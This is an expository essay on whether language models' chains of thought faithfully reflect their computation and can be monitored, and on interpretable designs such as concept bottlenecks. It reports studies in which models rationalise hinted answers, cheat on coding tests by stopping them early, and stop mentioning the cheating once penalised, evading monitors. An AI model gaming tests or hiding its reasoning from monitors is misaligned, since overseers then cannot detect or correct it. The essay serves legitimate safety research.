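Barez and colleagues class this case as a "latent shortcut" and describe such text as lossy rather than false. That seems generous if the model never carried a digit, because the text then not only omits the lookup features but also describes a step that didn't happen.

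A second case from Lindsey's team does involve text written before the answer. The team gave a model a trigonometry problem it had to work through, along with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8 and the result was 4. According to the trace, it had worked in the opposite order, taking the 4 from the hint and choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

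In the 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues wrote that the intermediate steps in this case had little causal effect on the answer. In the revised version of November 2026, they describe the model as producing the 0.8 in order to reach 4. The revised account is more worrying for anyone who relies on editing tests. If the final step does use the 0.8, changing it to 0.6 might well change the answer, and the chain would pass the test. It would still be a misleading explanation, because the model produced the 0.8 only to reach an answer that the hint had already supplied.

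### Unfaithful or incomplete?

In "Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability", Barez and colleagues conclude from these results that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless someone verifies it by other means. They propose that the failures occur because a transformer works on many things in parallel, while a written chain is a single sequence. A transformer may recall 24 ÷ 3 as a fact, find it in the table for 8 and calculate it, all at the same time, but the chain can follow at most one of these routes. They accept that the text still helps people to check an answer, and that it can expose bad intentions even when it is incomplete.

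Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that most of the evidence comes from hint tests, and that these tests measure the wrong thing. Any explanation in words has to compress the computation, so one that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which answered questions with hints from a professor, from metadata or from black squares marking an option. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought left it out at least 80% of the time.

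They then applied two other measures to the chains that had failed. For the first, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B with black squares, 60% of the failed chains passed, and more than 20% passed in many other settings. For the second, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer without a chain changed. For the same Llama model, at least half of the testable chains contained a step that changed this answer when forgotten.

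#### Drawing more chains

If a model omits a hint only because it is compressing its reasoning, it should mention the hint in some other attempt. So the researchers sampled up to 128 chains for each question and measured faithful@k, which is how often at least one of $k$ chains mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, faithful@k reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at $k = 16$, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-squares hints, it hardly rose for any of the three models as $k$ increased. For Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, it rose with all three hints.

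This is weaker evidence than it looks. If each chain has a probability $p$ of mentioning the hint, independently of the others, then

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.13$ and $k = 16$, the result is 0.89. So a model could score that high even though 87% of its chains don't mention the hint, and a user normally reads only one chain. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise, together with the flat lines for the other hints, is evidence against the mentions being due to chance. But the formula rises with $k$ for any $p$ above zero, though barely when $p$ is tiny. The different curves may only show that models mention professors more often than metadata.

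In their abstract, Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but their experiment doesn't directly test this because it gave the models more attempts, not longer ones. The language model that judged the chains was also unreliable. Only 36% of the chains it labelled as mentioning the hint really did, and it found only 31% of those that did. These errors roughly cancel in an average, but under faithful@k, one wrong label among 16 chains is enough to count as a success. The results from the other two measures held when the researchers repeated them on chains with no hint words at all.

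#### Following the hint through the chain

Their best experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the chain the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

Suppose the hinted answer has a 10% probability without the hint. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the original chain of thought raises it to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Keeping the original question but substituting the chain written with the hint raises it to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points. Most of the hint's influence then passes through the chain, even if the chain never mentions the hint.

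With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was usually larger with metadata, which states the answer outright, while the indirect effect was usually larger with black squares. This is good evidence that a chain of thought that omits the hint isn't just added after the decision.

But the experiment doesn't show that the chain accurately reports why the model gave its answer. A chain that argues for C on invented grounds, because a professor favoured C, will also make C more likely. It would have a large indirect effect and still mislead anyone who took it as the reason. Barez and colleagues had already distinguished a causal chain, whose steps affect the answer, from a faithful one, and the experiment shows that many chains are causal even when they don't mention an influence like the professor's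 preference.

#### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about definitions. Both sides agree that models often switch to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify every causally important factor, which by the test's design includes any hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava judge faithfulness by whether the chain's contents match the model's computation, and treat omissions as a separate fault. Experiments can't settle which definition of "faithful" to use. Barez and colleagues have also changed their definition, which in the 2025 version still strictly required the reasoning to be sound.

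The stricter definition is more useful for explaining why a model gave its answer, because an account that leaves out the deciding factor doesn't do that. A looser definition is enough for a safety monitor, which needs only some sign of trouble in the text.

A narrower, factual question is how often models leave out a decisive cause. Published estimates of how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges such a cause range from 39% to 95%, depending on the hints and the judge. Another question is whether models leave the cause out because they are compressing their reasoning. The evidence favours this explanation for the professor hint on some models, but gives it little support for the metadata and black-square hints.

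A third question is whether the written sentences accurately describe the model's computation. The defence that a chain of thought is merely incomplete doesn't cover the carried digits or the backwards cosine, because those are errors in what the model wrote. Hint tests don't measure this kind of error, because they check only whether one particular sentence is missing. In their revised paper, Barez and colleagues concede part of the reply, that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they maintain that any notable amount is dangerous. Neither side reports how often written steps are false. Measuring that would require tracing the computation behind each step, as Lindsey and colleagues did for a single sum.

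## When does a model have to reason in its written text?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot solve some problems without writing something down first. A forward pass, which is one trip from the embedding to the unembedding, takes a token through perhaps 80 layers. If a problem needs more sequential steps than those layers can carry out, the model has to finish the work in later passes, and the only result that returns to the bottom layer is the token it has just produced. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing down your working on a hard maths problem.

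Attention seems to offer a way round the limit, since it lets a new token draw on internal vectors from earlier positions. But layer 30 at the new position can draw only on the vectors that entered layer 30 at the earlier ones. Information moves sideways and upwards, never down. A result that first appears at layer 79 has one layer left in which to be useful, unless the model writes it out. For a model with $L$ layers that writes $n$ tokens before its answer, the longest possible sequence of layers behind the answer is

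$$L\,(n+1).$$

If the written tokens carry no information about the computation, the longest sequence is only $L$, however many tokens there are.

Suppose a prompt describes thirteen people, A to M, and lists in scrambled order who hands parcels to whom. A's parcel changes hands twelve times. If one pass can follow three links, the model needs four passes:

| Pass | Starts from | Links followed | Result |
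|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 to 3 | D, which the model writes down |
| 2 | D | 4 to 6 | G, which the model writes down |
| 3 | G | 7 to 9 | J, which the model writes down |
| 4 | J | 10 to 12 | M, the answer |

The model has to write at least three intermediate results. In general, a model that follows $k$ links per pass needs to write at least $\lceil n/k \rceil - 1$ intermediate results for a chain of $n$ links. Each result is a bottleneck, so editing it should change the answer in a predictable way. If someone changes the G to a C, the model should follow the remaining six links from C and answer I, unless it detects the mistake and starts again.

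### What the argument leaves open

It's hard to predict how many links a transformer can follow in one pass, because it can do many computations at once. It could work out where every person's parcel goes after two steps, combine those results to get four steps, and then eight and sixteen. That would cover all twelve links in four rounds instead of twelve. So even if a person needs many steps to solve a problem, a model may not have to write them down. The limit applies to steps that must happen in sequence, or for which the model hasn't learned a shortcut.

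If a model can solve a problem in one pass, it can still write a chain of thought, but it doesn't need one to answer. This is probably why Lanham and colleagues could cut short the chains on easy science questions with almost no effect on the answers.

The argument also concerns how much information the text must carry, not what its words mean. After the first pass, the model has to convey which of thirteen people has the parcel, which takes less than four bits. The letter D would do, but so would any code with thirteen different words, including harmless ones such as "so" and "then". Models learn to write from human text, in which D usually stands for D, so we have some reason to expect the ordinary meaning, but the number of layers doesn't guarantee it.

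### Chains that the answer needs

Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, used this reasoning to explain why models so often leave hints out of their chains. A model can use a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours C, in a single pass and then write an argument for C. If the task is too hard for one pass, the model has no answer to rationalise when it starts writing, so Emmons and colleagues expected the chain to be revealing. It was in their tests, where models could hide what they were doing from a monitor (usually another language model that reads the chain) only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

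METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a similar result by making the clues in the hint test harder to use. When a model had to reason at length to use the clue, its chain almost always showed that reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR therefore asks whether a chain contains enough information to monitor a model in practice, a lower standard than containing everything relevant to the decision. METR suggests treating the chain more as a scratchpad for memory and planning than as a story about the model's reasoning.

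This seems the right way to think about long chains, although a scratchpad can show that a model used a clue even if the model never states that the clue decided the answer.

The argument also has a gap, which Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. A model may need its chain to reach the answer, but not everything that influences the answer has to appear in the chain. They imagine a model that has to convert a patient's laboratory values into familiar units before it can make a diagnosis. It has to write out the conversion, but the patient's age could then affect the diagnosis in a single pass. In the parcel example, the model has to write D, G and J, but if the parcel's colour affects the final pass, the model doesn't have to mention it.

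To test this, they gave hard classification problems to four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. They counted a chain as necessary if the model gave the target answer a probability below 1% when it had to answer immediately. Then they compared how often it reached that answer with a particular fact in the prompt ($p_{\text{with}}$) and without it ($p_{\text{without}}$):

$$R = \frac{\max(0,\; p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}})}{p_{\text{with}}}.$$

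Suppose a model makes the right diagnosis 50% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Then $R$ is 0.2, so the patient's sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. If only 1% of the chains for correct diagnoses mention that influence, they disclose it in at most a twentieth of the cases where it mattered.

On a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses that needed a chain, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never mentioned either influence. The method can't identify which individual responses were affected, and it assumes that a fact with a clear effect on the answer should be mentioned. But it rules out the explanation that the model had settled on its answer before it started writing.

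Bürger and colleagues also found omissions in a stricter test, which covered influences that the model could not process separately from a necessary chain. Such an influence might slightly bias many steps that mainly serve another purpose. Bürger and colleagues suggest that chains become reliable only when handling the influence itself takes many consecutive passes, and that the tasks Emmons and colleagues used were probably of this kind. Bürger's team didn't test that suggestion, but it fits the layer argument, by which a model only has to write down the results that later passes need.

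### Dots and borrowed traces

When a chain helps a model, the words are not always what helped. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero under a form of clock arithmetic. With a row of meaningless dots before the answer, the models solved lists that similar models could not solve without the dots.

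Each dot gives the model another position at which its layers can work, even though the dot contains no information. Different positions can check different combinations of numbers at the same time, and the last position can collect the results through attention. This works because no check depends on the result of another. The dots add parallel computation, but the longest sequence of layers is still $L$. If the model in the parcel example can follow at most three links in sequence, a row of dots would therefore not let it follow the fourth.

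The models learned to use the dots only after training on worked examples that broke the problem into independent parts. Ordinary language models may not learn this on their own, and dots did not help the large model that Lanham and colleagues tested. But the experiment shows that the length of a chain doesn't measure how much the model used the words in it. Readable sentences could serve the same purpose as dots, while the model solves the problem in the layers above them.

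In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example gave a maze, a trace of the steps that a standard search algorithm called A* takes to solve it, and then the path. A* follows strict rules, so a program can check every step of a trace. Models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path. The researchers then trained new models on examples that paired each maze with a trace from a different maze. These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

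A trace from another maze can't contain the intermediate results for this one, at least if we read it in the ordinary way. So the traces did not help by describing a search through the maze. This is strong evidence against assuming that text that looks like reasoning must be reasoning.

This is less of a problem for the claim that deep computations have to go through the text, which doesn't imply that every written trace carries such a computation. The model also writes the path one move at a time, and each move returns as input, so some of the sequential work may happen in the answer. And these models had never learned from human language, which gives words a settled use before any training in reasoning begins. The model that Lanham and colleagues studied did calculate with the numbers in its chain, even after they had altered one. Researchers have to test each model to find out whether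 the words in its chain have their ordinary meaning for it, and they can do so by editing the text.

### What training does to the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a monitor can learn something from chains of thought. Models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and they often do so on other tasks out of a habit acquired in training. The habit is easier to lose than the need, and the researchers call this opportunity for monitoring "fragile".

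They worry about several developments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, may reward correct answers without giving the model a reason to keep its text legible. Developers may also reward chains of thought that look good, or train the final answers in ways that also change the chains of thought. New architectures may let models reason without text at all.

The clearest evidence comes from training that rewards good-looking chains. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests stop early. At first the model often stated its plan in its chain, so a weaker model could catch the cheating by reading the chain. The researchers then penalized chains that the weaker model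 flagged. With a strong enough penalty, the reasoning model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

The layer argument helps explain this result. Deciding to stop a test early is a short step, so the model can probably do it in one pass and loses little by leaving it out of the text. A plan with many dependent steps would be harder to hide, though training might still teach the model to write it in misleading words.

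Google has since measured a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The chain was exposed to the reward during this run, according to the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating in the chains fell by 61%. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the chain rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the chains were hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before. Training pressure on the chain therefore likely caused the model to mention its cheating less.

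OpenAI has committed to not directly optimising the chains of thought of its frontier models. The Decoder explains that even rewarding shorter or tidier chains could make them a worse record of what the model is doing.

The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only results, is less clear. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scales tested did not make chains of thought meaningfully harder to monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites evidence that training on tasks with checkable answers can make chains easier to monitor, depending on the mix of training data.

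Researchers have also tested whether a model can control its chain of thought, for instance by leaving out a topic when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this. Larger models did somewhat better, but more post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text) made them worse. In November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), also from OpenAI, found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. Both results could hold if the effect depends on the kind of training, but the earlier one now looks like a poor basis for confidence that models will stay bad at this in the long term.

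Training can also make a model's chains of thought more revealing. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues rewarded models for chains that carry information about the models' own outputs. They tried this on three models whose chains had become less revealing, one of them through training against a monitor, and all three improved. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so a model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

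Their paper distinguishes chains that lack the relevant information, chains that contain it in a form nobody can understand, and clear chains that the monitor misreads. The reward mainly addresses missing information. It might do little to explain the output, though, because a chain that only states the answer provides plenty of information about the output without giving reasons for it.

### More work in a single pass

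Even if nobody puts pressure on the text, models may come to need it less. In the parcel example, a model that can follow six links per pass has to write down only one intermediate result, and a model that can follow twelve doesn't have to write down any.

Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a written chain of thought. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of initial training, so this suggests that ordinary progress makes written reasoning less necessary. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading companies to publish how the two are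 related in their own models. Wang and colleagues call the ability to reason without a chain an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, because a model that doesn't need a chain may still write an informative one.

Models have quickly become able to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of how hard a maths problem models can solve without any written working, measured by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model reached about 6 minutes. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues,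 2026), states that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than expected.

Given these figures, "the model must have written this down" is a much weaker inference than it was a year ago. A problem that looks long to a person may now fit into a single pass, because a model may recall a useful theorem or test many cases in parallel where a student would work through one idea after another. The figures don't show that Astra has overcome the limit on its layers.

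Astra's architecture may be part of the reason. News reports in September 2026 said that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design also called recurrent depth, which passes each token through the same layers several times before producing the next one. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, gives two smaller models as examples: Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice for a total of 44 steps, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times for a total of 192. Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

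Fortune (2026) reported that the method leaves part of the model's chain of thought unexpressed. That is a little misleading, because no transformer writes out the work done inside its layers. A looped model does more of that work per token, as an ordinary model with extra layers would, but it still has to sample a token before it can start again at the first layer. If $k$ loops turn $L$ layers into $kL$ steps, the longest sequence of steps behind an answer that follows $n$ written tokens grows from $L(n+1)$ to $kL(n+1)$. The written tokens are still as much of a bottleneck for any computation that needs more than $kL$ steps in sequence.

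OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the computation in Astra is at most about twice as deep as in GPT-4, a model from 2023. If so, depth may explain only part of Astra's improvement, though doubling the depth can more than double what a model can do. For example, with the parcel shortcut, three rounds cover eight links and six cover sixty-four. Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper on monitorability, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki has warned against a race into unmonitorability.

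### Passing vectors instead of words

A latent-reasoning model removes the bottleneck. In an ordinary model, the input at the next position is the embedding of the sampled token:

$$h_{0,\,t+1} = \mathrm{embed}\bigl(\text{token sampled at position } t\bigr).$$

Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, let a model skip the sampling. During its reasoning steps, the final vector at one position becomes the input at the next:

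$$h_{0,\,t+1} = h_{L,\,t}.$$

The model can then do any number of passes before it writes a word. In the parcel example, it could follow all twelve links in four passes, as before, but D, G and J would never appear as text. The sequence of layers is just as long as with a written chain, and the architecture doesn't require the model to put its intermediate results into words.

A vector can also hold much more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers, with 16 bits each, could in principle carry 65,536. Choosing a word commits the model to one next step, or at least to one way of writing it, but a vector can represent several possible steps at once. Hao and colleagues found signs that their model did this on logic problems that required a search. It did better on some of these problems than a model that wrote out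 its reasoning, but worse on school maths problems.

People can still try to read such a vector. Hao and colleagues applied the unembedding to one during an arithmetic problem and got plausible intermediate numbers. This method is the logit lens, so it is again uncertain whether the listed words capture what the vector does. In a written chain, the reader sees the same token that enters the next pass. When the reasoning is latent, the next pass receives the whole vector, but the reader sees only the words the lens picks out.

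## Can a model be built so that its readable part carries its reasons?

Latent reasoning widens the gap between what a model uses and what a person can read. Several research groups have tried to close that gap through the design of the model. Some force the answer to depend only on things a person can read, and others make a network's parts few or simple enough for a person to follow directly. These designs are useful tests even for people who will never deploy them, because each one removes a known obstacle, such as a bypass. Any misreading that remains must then have another cause.

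### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split an image classifier into two stages:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

The encoder $g$ takes an image $x$ and produces scores $\hat{c}$ for a list of concepts that people chose in advance. The predictor $f$ computes the answer $\hat{y}$ from those scores alone. In one application, $x$ was a knee X-ray, the concepts were ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs, and $\hat{y}$ was a grade for the severity of arthritis. In another, the encoder scored 112 attributes, such as wing colour, from a photograph of a bird, and the predictor used those scores to choose one of 200 species.

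Since $f$ has no other input, nothing can bypass the concepts. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that score and run $f$ again. This is a form of patching in which the designers fixed the meaning of the replaced number before training. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the average error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. These corrections were simulated using the true labels, so they don't show how well a real radiologist would do.

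The bottleneck model was about as accurate as an ordinary network. On X-rays, the best versions did slightly better (an error of 0.418 against 0.441), and on birds the best version did slightly worse (19.9% wrong against 17.5%). The bottleneck also made the concepts easier to recover. It got 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for a probe on an ordinary network.

But corrections helped only if training had put enough weight on the concepts. Koh and colleagues often trained both stages together, using a number $\lambda$ to set how much the concepts counted relative to the answer. When $\lambda$ was very small on the X-rays, giving the model the true concepts made its answers slightly worse. The scores still had their labels and $f$ still had no other input, but $f$ had learned to use something in the scores besides the concepts.

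### What a score of 0.59 can hide

Suppose a bottleneck has one concept, "bone spur", and any score above 0.5 counts as a yes. The encoder also picks up which hospital took the X-ray, and hospital B treats the worst cases.

| X-ray | Score | Displayed concept | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spur, hospital A | 0.51 | Yes | Mild |
| Bone spur, hospital B | 0.59 | Yes | Severe |
| No bone spur, hospital A | 0.41 | No | Mild |
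| No bone spur, hospital B | 0.49 | No | Severe |

The displayed concept is always correct, and the answer depends only on its score. But the predictor uses only the score's second decimal, so bone spurs make no difference to the answer. Scores of 0.51 and 0.59 both mean yes to bone spurs, but their second decimals encode different hospitals. A score with two decimals has about a hundred possible values, so it can carry up to 6.6 bits, compared with one bit for a yes or no.

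Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that it can happen even when training hasn't rewarded the encoder for helping the predictor. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct label was always no, so the concepts should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on its scores. The predictor got 69% right, where guessing gives 50%.

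The scores were useful because each one depends on how far an image lies from a boundary, such as the one between 4s and other digits. Two images can both be classified as not 4s and still lie at different distances from that boundary, and those distances give some information about which digits they are.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes this information. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on data where the concepts had nothing to do with the answer. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Park found that rounding lowered accuracy only slightly on real images, from 67.5% to 67.3% on birds and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 kinds of object. Park's own model uses yes-or-no concepts but also learns which ones tend to occur together, and it reached 72.4% on birds.

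Rounding each concept to yes or no limits how much information it can carry, but doesn't determine what it means. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts, with no real-world meaning, captured more about the images than they expected. A list of 112 yes-or-no answers has $2^{112}$ possible combinations, far more than an encoder needs to label 200 species in a private code. If the encoder is trained only on the concept labels, training doesn't reward it for developing such a code. But the design still doesn't guarantee anything about how the encoder classifies an X-ray as showing a bone spur.

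#### Finding a leak

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $I$ is the information two quantities share, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $y$. In the hospital example, if bone spurs are equally common at both hospitals, the true concept provides no information about the answer, but the score fully determines it, so the measure takes its highest value, 1.

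A leak can be invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on the same artificial data. The models predicted concepts with 99.3% and 99.5% accuracy, and answers with 99.0% and 99.1% accuracy. When the researchers supplied the true concepts, one model did as well as possible, while the other fell 30 percentage points short. Putting more weight on the concepts during training reduced leakage in models without rounding, but never to zero. A model can also leak even if it responds well to corrections.

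In some models the bottleneck exists only in the diagram. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that several recent designs compute the concept scores from an image's vector $e$ with one matrix and the answer with another:

$$W_f(W_c\, e) = (W_f W_c)\, e = W e.$$

The two matrices can be multiplied into one, so the concepts in the middle may make no difference. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and then with terms from Roman law. The models still classified over 85% of images correctly on a benchmark with 100 kinds of object.

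Their remedy is to put a ReLU inside the encoder so that the matrices can no longer merge. This probably won't prevent all leakage, since the digit encoder that leaked also used ReLUs. They also suggest testing every concept model with irrelevant concepts, which seems more important. If a model does as well with irrelevant concepts as with wing colour, then wing colour is not the reason for its answer.

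#### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model can't recognise reptiles reliably if its list leaves out "scales". With only 22 bird attributes, a model designed not to leak got 47.6% of species right. Another model, with the same 22 attributes plus 500 unlabelled numbers as an open bypass, got 73.3% right.

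Leaky models often ignore corrections, but Espinosa Zarlenga avoided this by also training the model to answer well when it received the true concepts. After this training, the leaky and non-leaking models shared an average of 4.3 of their five heaviest inputs for each species. Two non-leaking models trained from different random seeds shared 4.5, so the leaky model seems to use the attributes in much the same way as a non-leaking one.

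This is a good argument for using the leaky model, but a weaker one for treating its concepts as its reasons. The extra 26 percentage points came from information outside the 22 attributes, so on many photographs the attributes alone would not have produced the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for a model with no leakage, because although it makes more mistakes, its concepts account for all of its answers, including the wrong ones.

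### Selecting the words first

A bottleneck can also be made of words. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes models that turn an image into a caption, then classify the image from that caption alone. Adding one concept typical of the correct class to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the models most often got wrong. The classifier clearly uses the caption, although the added concept was likely to help because it was chosen using the right answer.

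When the input is already text, a model can simply delete most of it. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed this in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). A selector $s$ marks each word to keep with a 1 and each word to drop with a 0, and a predictor $f$ receives only the words that remain:

$$m = s(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(m \odot x).$$

If the selector keeps only "a waste of two hours" from a film review, the predictor can't use the sentence about the acting, because that sentence is deleted before the predictor combines information from different words. An attention weight of zero doesn't guarantee this, because information from the zero-weighted word may already have been mixed into the representations of other words.

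*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), co-written by researchers from both sides of the 2019 attention dispute, further separates choosing the words from making the prediction. One model learns the task from the full text, and a method such as attention or gradients scores its input words. A simple rule keeps the highest-scoring words, and a second model learns the task from those alone. Because the other words are deleted, the second model's prediction can depend only on the words that were kept, even if the scores don't faithfully reflect how the first model made its prediction.

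Jacovi and Goldberg objected in 2021 that the selector may already have made the decision. It has access to the whole text, so it can classify the review and then choose words that encode the answer. Suppose it keeps a comma from every negative review and a full stop from every positive one. The predictor soon learns this code and gets every answer right. It used only the comma to label a review negative, but nobody would accept a comma as the reason the review is negative. Choosing one word from a 179-word review can encode about 7.5 bits, and the answer takes only one bit.

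A selector could reach the answer "negative" from the whole review, then keep "waste" because it is the clearest negative word. The highlighted word would look like evidence for the answer, even though the selector chose it to convey an answer it had already reached. Readers would be more likely to suspect a problem if the highlight were a comma. Training the selector and predictor separately removes the reward for inventing a code, but the selector's scores still come from a model that has learned to predict the answer. The guarantee therefore covers which words the predictor used, but not why the selector chose them.

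### Experts with topic names

Many large language models make another kind of hard choice at almost every layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, several smaller networks called experts take the place of one large MLP, and a router sends each token to only a few of them:

$$\mathrm{MoE}(h) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \mathrm{TopK}(r(h))} w_i\, E_i(h).$$

The router $r$ scores every expert for each token, and each expert $E_i$ among the top $k$ gets weight $w_i$. An expert the router doesn't choose contributes nothing to that token at that layer. A list of the chosen experts is therefore a reliable record of which parts of the network ran.

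People often give the experts names such as "the code expert". *RouterInterp* (2026) describes a 2024 study of Mixtral, an early open-weight model of this kind, which found that routing hardly varied with the source of the text and followed syntax more closely than topic. *RouterInterp* repeats the test by dividing a source's share of an expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If legal texts supply 5% of both, the ratio is 1. A true legal expert would have a ratio many times higher, and most other experts would have ratios close to 0. The measured ratios stayed close to 1. The paper proposes instead that each expert covers many small, unrelated niches.

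Topic does matter, though at a finer scale than whole experts. Legal and medical texts contain different words, so a router that responded only to individual words would still seem to respond to topics. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (November 2026) controls for this by comparing only tokens that appear in all 18 of its groups of text. The same token still selected different neurons in different domains. Some neurons inside an expert served one domain while the expert as a whole served several, so a topic name may suit a neuron better than an expert. Only 6 to 11 kinds of token appeared in all the groups, covering 9% to 16% of the text, so the result may not hold for rarer words.

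Researchers can design a router to divide tokens more sharply among experts. In *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a 1.3-billion-parameter model with such a router sent 78% of code tokens to one expert and 71% of proper nouns to another. But the code expert also received 65% of the maths tokens, and code may not be most of what it processes. For example, if code made up 5% of the text and this expert handled 10% of all tokens, code would be 39% of its input.

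Some tokens can't be labeled by topic. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) used Wikipedia articles in languages with different scripts to make its domains as distinct as possible, but still had to set aside digits, punctuation and names because they appear in every language.

Routing also describes only what goes into an expert. An expert that receives mostly code could be doing something as general as closing brackets, and the routing record wouldn't show that. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) therefore measures separately which tokens an expert receives and which words its output promotes. It measures the output with the logit lens, which is less reliable in early layers, so there it relies mainly on the routing.

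### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the whole network easier to trace, rather than restricting what an answer can depend on. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A zero weight means one part has no direct effect on another, so a researcher has far fewer connections to follow.

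They set the models 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
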